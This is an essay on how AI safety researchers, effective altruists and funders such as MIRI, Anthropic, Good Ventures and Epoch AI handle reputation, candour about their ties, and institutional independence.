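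MIRI also couldn't foresee which connections would hurt it later. It moved away from singularity enthusiasts and towards effective altruists, who were a promising source of money and talent. Ten years later, after FTX collapsed, critics criticized the whole field for its ties to effective altruism.

### The academic route

A sober name may persuade academics to look at an organisation's work, but they may still not find it worthwhile. Open Philanthropy describes MIRI's research after 2013 as highly theoretical. Much of it concerned logic and how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, while most machine-learning researchers build and test systems.

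Other safety researchers presented problems at machine-learning conferences in a form that people there would recognise. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, for example, described a game between a human and a robot, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in mathematics that readers can check whatever they think about the singularity. The robot tries to satisfy the human's preferences but doesn't know what they are, so it has to learn them from what the human does. This uncertainty also gives it a reason to let the human switch it off, because the human's attempt to do so suggests that it is doing something the human doesn't want.

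Hadfield-Menell later complained on Twitter about LessWrong users' response to the idea. He had offered it as a precise language for describing some alignment problems, but they attacked it as a failed solution to all of them. He kept his distance from the community as a result. He said an economist who wrote about alignment got a similar response there and, as far as he knew, never returned to the subject. He guessed that at least four out of five trained researchers who tried to engage on LessWrong had the same experience.

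Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this. He counted more than 100 posts and 500 comments about the idea, and noted that Hadfield-Menell had never explained himself there. Habryka also thought Russell had publicly promoted the idea as a solution. Lawrence Chan, who had worked at Russell's research centre, blamed both the centre for making little effort to communicate and MIRI for being uncharitable about the papers. The "four out of five" figure is a guess made in frustration, and nobody else could check the story about the economist. Still, Hadfield-Menell was an academic already working on AI safety, and the field's best-known forum put him off.

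Another alignment researcher blamed MIRI's attitude more directly. He wrote that its contempt for experimental work had put people off for years, and that anyone who raised alignment with machine-learning researchers first had to explain that they didn't share that contempt. He had also mentored three newcomers who wrongly believed they needed advanced mathematics to contribute. A member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI didn't despise experiments and thought well of several people outside its programme, but believed the whole field, MIRI included, was falling far short of what was needed. The critic accepted that he had misread "this isn't enough" as "you are only pretending". How widely others shared his impression matters more than his mistake, because researchers will avoid an institute they think despises their work, even if they are wrong.

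The academic route also has a drawback. *What just happened?*, a critical history of this practical style of alignment research, contends that the work helped the three leading AI companies build more powerful systems "under the banner of safety". If so, some researchers lost their reputation as eccentrics but became harder to distinguish from the companies, and critics who once called them credulous can now accuse them of serving the companies' interests.

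### Professionals and influencers

A former physicist who works for ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, advises researchers who speak in public to act as professionals and not as influencers. He says an influencer's audience cares about the person and wants their opinions on everything, while a professional's audience wants expertise in one subject. A professional who posts about an unrelated political dispute will therefore annoy half the audience and persuade almost nobody. The post also gives opponents something to quote against its author and everyone else who warns about AI.

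He illustrates the point with a public conversation between Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton remarked that someone who wanted to invade the Capitol would only need to talk other people into it. Sanders probably agreed, but he paused and changed the subject. The adviser thinks this was because Sanders wanted an authority on AI, and a political aside made Hinton less useful to him.

Some of the physicist's readers thought the advice was out of date. They replied that experts who claim to be neutral have lost much of the public's trust, and that people are good at guessing a speaker's politics from what the speaker leaves unsaid. Another reader noted that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, had just named effective altruism as an enemy. The physicist answered that he had never been an effective altruist. That was a fair reply for him, but it also shows how little control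 researchers have over which side others place them on. Researchers who stay out of unrelated quarrels give others one less excuse to label them, but they may still be labeled.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI has worked with online creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", and the physicist's job includes recruiting creators. A viewer who sees ControlAI's name next to such a title has good reason to suspect hype, even if the physicist could defend the arrangement as a division of labour in which experts protect their credibility and entertainers find the audience.

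### Effective altruists consider their own brand

After the FTX collapse, some leaders of effective altruism also wondered whether their causes would do better without the effective altruism name. In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy set up a working group on the question with colleagues and people from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and an Oxford research institute. The group met twice, and eight people then answered an anonymous survey. Their ratings of the damage from FTX and related events ranged from 3 to 6 and averaged 4.5, on a scale where 5 meant moderate and 10 catastrophic. They also scored a list of proposals.

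| Proposal | Answers from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for) |
|---|---|
| Avoid large media campaigns for effective altruism as such | Seven from 6 to 8, one at 4 |
| Replace at least one effective altruism conference with one on existential risk or AI risk | All from 7 to 9, average 7.9 |
| Move outreach from effective altruism to its separate causes (5 means no change) | Nearly all from 6 to 8, one at 3 |
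| Rename the Effective Altruism Forum | Three from 6 to 8, five from 1 to 4 |
| Stop using the term "effective altruism" | All from 0 to 3 |

Members of the group wanted AI safety to recruit under its own name, but they didn't want to hide effective altruism. Six of the eight agreed that a significant part of the movement's outreach understated how much worries about existential risk motivated it, and that this was a problem. Separation could make recruitment more honest, since a student who joins an AI safety group knows from the start what it cares about.

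The survey covers the opinions of eight insiders, most of whom worked for organisations with an interest in the answer. It can't show whether outsiders would trust AI safety more under a separate name. The group had no power to decide anything, and Open Philanthropy was already planning to shift some of its spending from general effective altruism groups to groups devoted to particular causes.

### Student groups move out

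*AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide based on the experience of organisers from 13 student groups, reports that the number of university AI safety groups had risen from almost none to about 70 within a few years. Many began inside effective altruism groups and have since become more independent. One reason is that some students who are curious about AI avoid anything connected with effective altruism, and some who are curious about effective altruism avoid anything connected with AI. A former organiser of Stanford's effective altruism group, writing in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, has argued that building AI safety groups generally does more good than building effective altruism ones.

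The student organisers couldn't agree on whether to deliberately distance themselves from effective altruism. Some groups shared organisers with the local effective altruism club, and members of each could motivate the other. But in a workshop poll, organisers opposed holding joint social events with that club by 9 votes to 3.5 (some evidently split their votes). They favoured working with a campus AI ethics club by 8 votes to 0.5, and such clubs could introduce them to people who cared about AI's present harms.

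The organisers did not hide their main concern to look respectable. They voted 9 to 0.5 that advertisements should mention catastrophic risk. But they voted 8 to 3.5 against being as truthful as possible in outreach if that meant sounding gloomy about humanity's chances. Students might therefore hear about the risk without learning how worried the organisers were.

An organiser at the University of Buenos Aires described how a separate group can reach new people. A physics professor came to its sessions to learn about reducing bias in her research and discovered a much larger subject. She might never have attended a meeting about effective altruism. But an odd reputation sometimes attracts people. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a student writes of being intrigued by hearing that Columbia's effective altruism club was a cult.

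The groups are also less separate from effective altruism than their names suggest. The Centre for Effective Altruism hired someone to create an independent source of support for AI safety groups, and most such support now comes from Kairos, an organisation that grew out of the Centre. A journalist who looked into a student group's history could still find that effective altruists were involved at the start.

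### Insularity and unconventional ideas

Critics of this strategy think people anxious to look respectable end up talking mainly to one another. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, describes a field that for years preferred private meetings with officials to public argument. It cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts from about two years earlier, in which the most common complaints about the field included its insularity and its overly theoretical arguments. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought quiet influence among the right people could itself look like a conspiracy, because an outsider would find it hard to trust the stated motives of people whose methods looked so much like seeking power.

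Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, makes the best case for keeping some distance from a mass movement. He argues that the field's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could destroy both. He adds that such a campaign might drop the concern about extinction in favour of causes that draw larger crowds, such as stopping data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate anyway and will listen to whoever turns up.

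Wanting to seem respectable can also change what researchers are willing to say. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) recalls experts warning ControlAI, whose campaign he started, that politicians would not listen to talk of human extinction. ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 backed its call for binding regulation. He concludes that worries about seeming extreme had kept others silent for no good reason.

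One reader was unimpressed because only 35 of the 112 signatories sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members, and an ordinary motion critical of AI had attracted 33. The reader looked up five of the 35 and found that just one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Signing a statement commits a politician to little, so the signatures aren't evidence that the campaign changed policy. But they show that dozens of politicians saw no great risk to their reputations in mentioning extinction, which was the point the experts had got wrong.

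Alfour's campaign and the physicist's advice come from the same organisation and are compatible. A researcher can avoid unrelated politics and disreputable allies while stating an unpopular conclusion about AI plainly. This separation is harder to defend when the researcher drops conclusions because of who else holds them.

Visible separation also carries a risk for new ideas, because nobody can tell which odd people will turn out to be right. In 2012 many academics would have counted the Singularity Institute itself among the groups to avoid. If everyone worried about AI had avoided it, they would have lost an early source of the arguments about extinction that prominent scientists now take seriously. Researchers can read and criticise an unusual argument without giving the person who made it a platform or sharing funding with them.

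MIRI has since returned to public outreach, which it had scaled back in 2013. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote the popular book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They met Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco the next month. People who saw him there could easily have taken MIRI for a protest group, though few would have confused it with Kurzweil's movement.

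## The case for candour about ties

Some people who care about the field's reputation think that hiding ties to a movement harms it more than the ties themselves do. They accept that a researcher may leave a movement or prefer not to discuss it. But they object when people with obvious ties to effective altruism (EA) answer a direct question as if they barely knew it. A listener who later learns the truth has reason to distrust them both for the tie and for trying to hide it. Most of these critics belong to EA or once did, so they would naturally like people to speak well of it. But someone who dislikes EA has at least as much reason to want straight answers about who is connected to it.

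### "EA-adjacent"

People who share effective altruism's ideas, friends or funders but don't want the name often call themselves "EA-adjacent". An April 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum attacked the habit. Its author, who still thinks well of the movement, traced the habit to the collapse of FTX in November 2022. He wrote that people who had happily called themselves effective altruists switched to "adjacent" after the collapse, although they hadn't changed their minds about the core ideas or about nearly all of their colleagues.

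He thought their reasoning was roughly that the name had become embarrassing, but that renouncing it loudly so soon after the scandal would look self-serving and be hard to square with continuing the same AI safety projects. So they left the forum, stopped using the term and talked about AI safety without it. He had no objection to any of that, but he saw a problem once somebody noticed and asked. A person who asks a well-known researcher about effective altruism usually knows something about the researcher's past already, so a vague answer is unlikely to hide the connection and makes an innocent one look guilty.

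He offered several guesses about why clever people do this. Some grew up when a slight connection to an offensive person could ruin a reputation. Others may have hired communications advisers who told them not to commit to anything. Others privately define an effective altruist as an overconfident utilitarian who ignores every other view, so they can sincerely say they aren't one. The person asking usually means something simpler, such as someone who goes to the conferences and writes on the forum.

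His preferred explanation was trauma. Early members had seen a student philosophy club grow within about ten years into a movement with more than $40 billion behind it, and then lose over half of that in two or three days. He thinks they came to believe that everyone blamed them, when most outsiders had barely heard of effective altruism. He called the essay "incomplete speculation", fairly, since he was guessing at other people's states of mind, but his case against evasive answers doesn't depend on whether he was right about trauma.

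The habit is also older than he suggests. One reader recalled that many people in Britain who worked on the movement's causes already avoided the label before 2020, partly because they saw effective altruism as a question about how to do good rather than an identity. FTX gave them another reason to avoid the label.

Evasion, like an outright lie, gains trust on balance only if the chance of exposure is low. If getting caught loses four times as much trust as evasion gains, evasion is worthwhile only when fewer than one person in five knows about the tie or finds out. That may be true for an unknown researcher at a dinner party, but an executive whose interviewer has already looked up her husband is almost certain to be caught.

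Effective altruists also disagree about how much there is to gain. One guessed that at most a fifth of people in the technology industry had heard of the movement, and that they gave it little thought. Another replied that many people in AI had heard of it and disliked it. The evasive executive gains little by dodging the question if few people care, and if many do, more of them will recognise the dodge.

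### What Anthropic said about effective altruism

The best-known case began with a Wired profile of Anthropic, *If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born* (Levy, 2025). Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Levy that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and didn't identify with the terminology, which seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee who works on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, said she had met effective altruists there but "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

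Levy showed readers the contrast by reporting that Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded one of the movement's most prominent funders and had joined Anthropic that January. He also reported that Askell's former husband, William MacAskill, was one of the movement's originators.

Two days later a pseudonymous forum user published *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. The title borrows the phrase OpenAI's board used when it dismissed Sam Altman. The post and the comments below it listed many more ties:

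- Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, the movement's promise to give away a tenth of one's income, and Askell was the 67th. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to donate 80% of their shares in the company.
- He once lived in a group house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, at a time when he and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy.
- Many early and senior employees called themselves effective altruists or had worked for the movement's organisations.
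- All three members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which on paper has considerable power over Anthropic, had links to the movement. They were Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported.
- Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, historically three of the movement's largest funders, had invested early.
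- A 2017 wedding page for Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky described both as "excited about effective altruism".

Some of these items are weaker evidence than others. A company may not share its investor's opinions, and one commenter pointed out that a charity can take GiveWell's money without joining the movement. The pledges were more than ten years old, and another early signatory has since said that effective altruism became too stupid for him. The wedding page is harder to dismiss, because it shows that Amodei had known the movement well and liked it.

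Strictly speaking, she hadn't denied that. Someone can know a great deal about a subject without being "the expert", and she was free to stop identifying with the movement. Levy's article also doesn't give the exact question. The critics mainly objected to the impression the answers left. The post's author wrote that someone who read only Askell's words might imagine a company like Google, where people occasionally meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria.

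One Anthropic employee, who identifies as an effective altruist, agreed that the quotations were misleading on their own and wouldn't have given those answers. The employee said the company was far closer to the movement than almost any other large firm, but far less close than the movement's own organisations. The employee also had some sympathy for the two women, because a journalist who looks for the most damaging thing a person has ever said will usually find something. Askell, at least, displayed her pledge prominently on her own website, so she was not hiding much.

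Critics cared about the gap between the answers and the record because Anthropic also asks people to believe what it reports about the dangers of its own models, which outsiders often can't check. The post's author said that evasiveness about easily verified facts made it harder to trust Anthropic when the stakes were higher. This is a reasonable worry, though the evidence is two short quotations. Another commenter found it odd that anyone was surprised when executives of a company then worth about $61.5 billion talked like executives. That explains the answers but won't reassure people who had hoped Anthropic would be more honest than other companies.

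Anthropic's ties to effective altruism had never been secret. *Linkpost NY Times feature on Anthropic* reproduces parts of an earlier newspaper report, which described staff wearing clothes from effective altruism conferences to the office and found too many social and professional links to keep track of. Yet Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, described the movement's influence as "previously kept well hidden". He was wrong, but Anthropic's reticence had made the claim more plausible.

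Supporters of candour can fairly point out that reticence didn't protect Anthropic from the government either. In February 2026, while the company was resisting the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted lawful use of its models, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", in a post reproduced in *Department of War*. Anthropic replied the same day with its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Hegseth would probably have used a frank admission in the same way, though.

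Amodei has since given a fuller answer, comparing herself to someone who shares parts of a political ideology but has no affiliation. Forum users generally thought this was better, although one suspected that the company had changed its line only because people had laughed at the old one. Her new answer resembles the ones the April essayist had drafted for her. In one of these, she would have said that her husband was prominent in the movement and that her own involvement was limited to giving part of her income to effective charities.

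### Silence, renaming, denial and departure

People who argue about "distancing" often mean different things by it. A researcher can leave a tie unmentioned, call it something else, deny it or end it, and some of these are much more honest than others.

Hardly anyone objects when a researcher leaves out a tie that has no bearing on her subject. If she is lecturing on the internal workings of language models, she has no duty to tell the audience that she ran an effective altruism club at university. But if she is recommending a policy that would benefit her funder, listeners need to know who the funder is to judge her advice. One forum user estimated that effective altruists' shares in Anthropic might be worth from $5 billion to more than $30 billion. Another argued that with so much money at stake, outsiders can reasonably expect the movement to show that its proposals on AI don't favour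 the company.

People who call themselves "EA-adjacent" change how they describe their relationship to effective altruism, but not the relationship itself. The same is true of a local effective altruism group that adopts a neutral name and keeps the same programme. A new name can be more accurate than the old one, but it becomes misleading when the person using it won't explain it. The April essayist was impatient with people who say they "don't do labels", because a speaker can always add how far a label fits.

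Advocates of candour condemn denial, which for them includes answers that are literally true but leave the listener with a false belief. Amodei's first answer combined renaming with something close to denial. Her statement that she didn't identify with a term was a choice of words, but by disclaiming expertise she suggested that she knew little about the subject.

*You can just leave EA* argues that people who dislike effective altruism should leave, since they can keep their friends, conversations and ideas without the label. Money is harder to give up. The essay says that accepting it "creates a bond" for which the recipient must take responsibility, and that someone who can't do so may be better off without the money. Former members still have to answer questions about their past involvement. One PauseAI campaigner no longer identifies much with effective altruism, partly because PauseAI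 welcomes people who don't share effective altruist principles, but when asked, the campaigner always explains the connection and says that the principles are good.

### Honest reasons for distance

The April essay assumed that most people who avoid the label are protecting themselves. Several readers gave other reasons.

One reader thought the label misinforms outsiders, because effective altruism contains factions as different as the branches of Christianity and outsiders may know only one. A liberal Episcopalian talking to someone whose only idea of a Christian is a Mormon might hesitate to say "I'm a Christian", although it is true. Another reader, who had discovered the movement well after FTX, expected "effective altruist" to make people think of someone in technology who reads a lot of blog posts, rather than a way of choosing charities. People in this position use "adjacent" to warn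 that they don't accept the whole doctrine. The warning would be better if they also named the parts they reject.

Other people left on principle. The reader who made the comparison with Christianity had joined in 2012 and promoted the movement for years. They left over the views on race they believed were held by a writer popular with its members, and over its leaders' weak response when they complained. Another commenter insisted that the reader had misjudged the writer. Either way, the reader left out of disappointment, not to protect a career or because of FTX. Anthropic's staff may also have real disagreements with the movement, since many of the company's fiercest critics are effective altruists who think nobody should be building such systems yet.

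Some researchers don't disclose which movement they belong to because they want to look impartial. If people knew, they might discount the researcher's views on AI, as they would a baseball fan's prediction that his own team will win. But that is also a reason to tell them, because if membership does affect the researcher's judgement, the audience is right to make allowance for it.

People also find it hard to separate their own motives. One reader admitted to using "adjacent" for several reasons, including worries about future jobs and a half-conscious concern for status, and suspected that the strategic reasons were partly a flattering rationalization.

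Ozzie Gooen, a longtime member of the effective altruism community, argued that Anthropic's distance from the movement is good for both sides. Bankman-Fried had used effective altruism to promote FTX, so the movement shared in his disgrace. Anthropic may one day have a scandal of its own, and Gooen would prefer that the public not think of it as effective altruism's company. He had mixed feelings about the answers in Wired and didn't defend deception. The April essayist replied that he didn't object to distance. He thought Anthropic could keep just as much distance if it admitted some overlap and added that the philosophy didn't guide the company.

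Gooen's argument is a good reason not to advertise a tie, but it doesn't justify playing one down when questioned. In a scandal, journalists would find the same pledges, trustees and marriages, along with the earlier attempts to minimise them.

Full candour also has drawbacks. Several people thought it was unfair to quote an executive's wedding page, even if she runs one of the world's most powerful companies. One recruiter for the movement said that a fair number of candidates had turned down leadership jobs because they didn't want forum users scrutinising their private lives. It is easier to defend demanding openness about funding and past membership than about everything.

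### Saying what one believes about AI

The argument for candour about ties also applies to researchers' opinions. Many researchers soften what they say about AI because they expect a bad reaction, which is also why others avoid the name of effective altruism. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published in 2025, Nate Soares argues that expecting a bad reaction helps to cause one. Listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat it as shameful. They are more likely to take the same belief seriously if the speaker presents it as a serious concern that Nobel laureates share.

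Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest suggested that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares's longest example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to state openly that AI threatened human extinction and to propose rules strong enough to match. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped write it concluded that an even milder version might have survived. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He argues that the message about extinction hadn't reached the politicians who opposed such rules, because they talked about competition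 with China and about protecting established companies. He also thinks listeners sense something "fishy" when people who fear that everyone will die ask only for annual reports. He admits the episode fits both interpretations.

The reception of Soares's book with Yudkowsky gave him new evidence. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified praise and one was too busy. The friend who had worked on the bill was surprised, but noted that bluntness might still have failed in 2023. The sample is small, and an endorsement is a much smaller commitment than a vote in Congress. Most of the elected officials Soares asked declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private wouldn't do so in public. His essay also asked readers to order the book. These responses show that some serious people will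 tolerate plain talk about extinction, but not that plain talk changes laws.

One reader doubted that shame was common, saying he knew nobody who spoke timidly to officials because of it. Another answered that few people consistently say what they think when the stakes feel high. Soares distinguishes content from tone. By cowardice he means leaving out the main danger, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash.

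Bagiński and Buteau apply the argument to employees of AI companies. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, they address employees who joined to make AI safer, believe that the race between companies could end in extinction, and would prefer a ban. They argue that these employees should state these views publicly, though they may choose moderate language. In response, one reader endorsed a global ban or pause in writing for the first time, after doing so many times in conversation. Another doubted that a ban was the best thing to campaign for, or that employees' silence was what prevented one.

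An employee who publicly opposes what the employer is doing gives better evidence of independence than one who praises the company's safety team, because a publicist would be much less likely to voice that opposition. But the audience may still take candour for marketing, as many people did when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic spoke openly about extinction in September 2026. Employers can also prevent candour well before anyone speaks. The former OpenAI employee who told Transformer about the company's review of papers said it also affected which projects people were willing to take on.

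Among researchers, candour also means judging work on its merits. The machine-learning researcher Peter Hase advises colleagues to agree with work from AI safety or AI ethics when they think it is right and to disagree when they think it is wrong. In his experience, people in research labs often see "distancing" oneself from a camp or "aligning" with one as vaguely dishonest or too political. The camps' work also overlaps more than their reputations suggest. Redwood Research, a safety group, has worked on stopping language models from describing physical harm, a problem that academics outside the AI safety community had long studied. Hase's advice suits readers who can judge a paper, but a Senate aide with little time will still look at which camp it came from. Supporters of visible separation are therefore unlikely to find the advice sufficient.

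### AI safety without effective altruism

By 2026 effective altruists were arguing about members who no longer used the movement's name and said only that they worked on AI safety. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, had made AI its focus, and some local groups had taken neutral names.

One critic of the trend conceded that a label brings baggage and that nobody has to advertise where their ideas came from, but feared that organisations seeking influence in neutral language would eventually forget what they wanted it for. A person can join an "AI safety" group to prevent scams or copyright infringement, while its founders worry about extinction. The critic had met several people who had completed an introductory course run by BlueDot, a training organisation, and seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern. In this case, recruits learned less about the founders' motives from the new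 name than they would have from the old one, although supporters of separate names hope the change will make recruitment more honest.

The director of the 80,000 Hours website argued for continuing to teach effective altruism alongside AI. She reasoned that nobody yet knows which interventions will help, so the field needs people who keep asking what would do the most good and who will resist the money and status that AI offers. A hostile reader replied that effective altruism's work on AI safety had become "a talent program for Anthropic" and that more recruits would not make it more open-minded.

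People who work on other causes had a different complaint. One of them argued that a movement can't claim to value its methods above its conclusions while treating AI safety as the settled answer. Forethought, a research group, had once paid for dozens of doctoral students in many fields to study how to do the most good, but now concentrated on superintelligence. Someone in global health might therefore learn more at a global health conference than at an effective altruism one. Another participant disputed the gloomier claims about money. Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to the $100 million it already planned to give through GiveWell for 2026, and only 10 of 148 recent posts on one job board were explicitly about AI safety. The first writer admitted overstating the shortage of funds, but still found fewer grants and fellowships to apply for than five years earlier.

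Dropping the older name may be candid for someone who now cares only about AI, but someone whose beliefs, friends and funders haven't changed is only changing the label, and doing so affects the people who stay. The April essayist called this a free-rider problem. Each researcher who stops using the name becomes a little more respectable, while the association looks a little worse for everyone who still admits to it.

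## The case for independence built into institutions

Whether researchers avoid or accept the effective altruism label, outsiders still have to rely on what the researchers say about themselves. Some people in the field think such statements prove little, and want independence to show in who funds the research, what the contracts allow and whether outsiders can check the results. A sincere researcher can still depend on a donor who could close the organisation next year by withdrawing funding.

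Some of the measures they favour are easier to check, and harder to fake or undo, than others.

### Good Ventures leaves the rationalists

Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. For years it supplied most of the money for the grants that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. In June 2024 it announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It said that its leaders were overstretched, that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the work.

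The announcement didn't list the sub-causes. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), named only research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. Readers added work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Good Ventures would also no longer fund Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Habryka wrote in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) that Good Ventures would no longer pay for projects that did almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of their work.

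Habryka thinks reputation drove the change. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, which introduces a podcast interview with him, summarises his claim that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka says, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts admit the episode is one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written one.

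In an exchange under Berger's post, Moskovitz at first called Habryka's guess about reputation and "weird" projects basically right, and added that such projects also harmed the wider movement. He later withdrew this because he thought readers had misunderstood it. He said "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because each cause also used up his energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than his money. He had looked for areas where he felt little conviction and expected a lot of pain.

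Moskovitz also objected on moral grounds. Rationalists try to judge an idea separately from the person who offers it and from its unpleasant associations, a habit they call decoupling. Moskovitz thought decoupling made room for people with fringe opinions, even at events run by others. He wrote that he couldn't choose the community's norms, "but I can control whether I fuel it". Readers thought one of his examples referred to the dispute over Manifest, a 2024 conference at Lighthaven that critics attacked for the racist views of some attendees. He no longer wanted to find "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed only to discover I paid for the platform". Habryka replied that rationalists are very selective about whom they respect, and that someone who runs a platform has to let others reach their own conclusions about people he despises.

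The two accounts overlap more than the argument suggests. Moskovitz never denied that reputation mattered, and when Habryka later defended his own version, he said only that Moskovitz had confirmed its broad strokes. But Moskovitz said he felt responsible wherever his money ended up, while a funder who worried only about headlines would be content to support a group through an intermediary. His account also explains why he was willing to leave the community even if, as he put it, supporting it seemed to do good on balance.

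### What the withdrawal cost

Lightcone lost one of its three main funders. FTX's charitable fund had already gone, and half of any future grants from the third, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, would go towards repaying an advance. Habryka estimated that this left Lightcone with about a sixth of its earlier funding sources. In late 2024 it had around $200,000 in the bank and needed $3 million for the next year. Good Ventures' announcement can't explain all of Lightcone's financial problems, because its annual spending had already fallen from $8 million to $3 million in 2023, which had much to do with FTX.

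Individual donations kept Lightcone open. In 2025 they covered almost exactly the $3.1 million it spent beyond its own income. Habryka then warned that he would probably shut it down if the next appeal raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised on one donation site alone, towards a goal of $2 million. The break also made Lightcone more independent of Moskovitz, because it now relies on many small donors and a few large ones.

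Other groups lost time and confidence as well as money. Habryka described a chilling effect on people who still hoped for grants. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had caused one, but said he hadn't intended it and would try to limit it.

Good Ventures' withdrawal is strong evidence of its separation from the rationalists, because a loyal patron would have found it painful. By Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy had rated LessWrong better value than 80,000 Hours in a 2020 survey, at about $46 per unit of impact against $88. Good Ventures therefore stopped funding work that its own advisers had rated highly. A publicist would have avoided the withdrawal, since it angered the people most likely to defend Good Ventures and gained little favourable press.

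The withdrawal has weaknesses too. Outsiders could hardly check it, because Moskovitz decided to be "less legible" about the details, expecting critics to use them against him. Good Ventures can also reverse the withdrawal, and partly did in October 2025, when it became open again to funding work on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. The update didn't mention rationalist community building.

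Moskovitz once considered a more permanent arrangement, in which Good Ventures would give a large sum to a legally independent organisation that would choose the grants. His staff told him that critics would still blame him for the results, and he came to agree. He was unpopular in San Francisco for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for, when his only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed Boudin. Habryka thought an endowment was still worth having because it would have created a funder that was actually independent, whatever critics said.

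### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its newsletter the next month explained that the new name better reflected its role as a funder and adviser working with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A Forbes article listed on Good Ventures' *In the News* page says Moskovitz and Tuna are working to turn the organisation into a vehicle for several donors. The wiki page *Coefficient Giving* preserves a joke by the blogger Scott Alexander about spending $5 billion on a great reputation and then changing your name so that nobody knows who you are.

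His joke is a good answer to anyone who thinks the new name was a disguise. The organisation gave up a reputation it had spent heavily to build, and it told its readers its old name. But a name is easy to change, so the change is weak evidence of independence. The same was true of MIRI's new name in 2013, though MIRI at least sold its conference too. The withdrawal from rationalist groups is stronger evidence of independence.

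The claim behind the new name would make it informative. Berger had called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes, and Moskovitz hoped for an organisation that outsiders wouldn't treat as another name for his foundation. He offered to leave the board, or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less. Habryka doubted this would work, because he expected the staff to keep Moskovitz's reputation in mind when they advised anyone else. He thought a new donor with more than about $200 million should set up a separate organisation.

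Outsiders could settle much of this disagreement by looking at Coefficient Giving's accounts. If other donors supply a large share of the money and pay for projects Moskovitz dislikes, the organization has become more independent of him.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Funding damages trust most when people learn about it late. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI systems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support only around the time of that announcement.

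Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work, and some might have refused to help if they had. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and only a verbal agreement stopped it from training models on them. There is no public evidence that it broke the agreement, but a company that can see the answers should expect people to doubt its score.

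Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted the mistake in January 2025. Epoch's contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until about the time of o3's launch, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch then published who owned the problems and who could see them. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive.

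These steps came after a public complaint, so they are weak evidence of what Epoch would have done unprompted. The set of withheld solutions is still good evidence, because it removes an opportunity to cheat and nobody has to trust a promise. Epoch gave better evidence in April 2025, when it tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of only about 10%. OpenAI's higher figure wasn't necessarily false, since the company had tested a different version with more computing power. But a captured organisation would have been reluctant to publish a score that its sponsor can't have welcomed.

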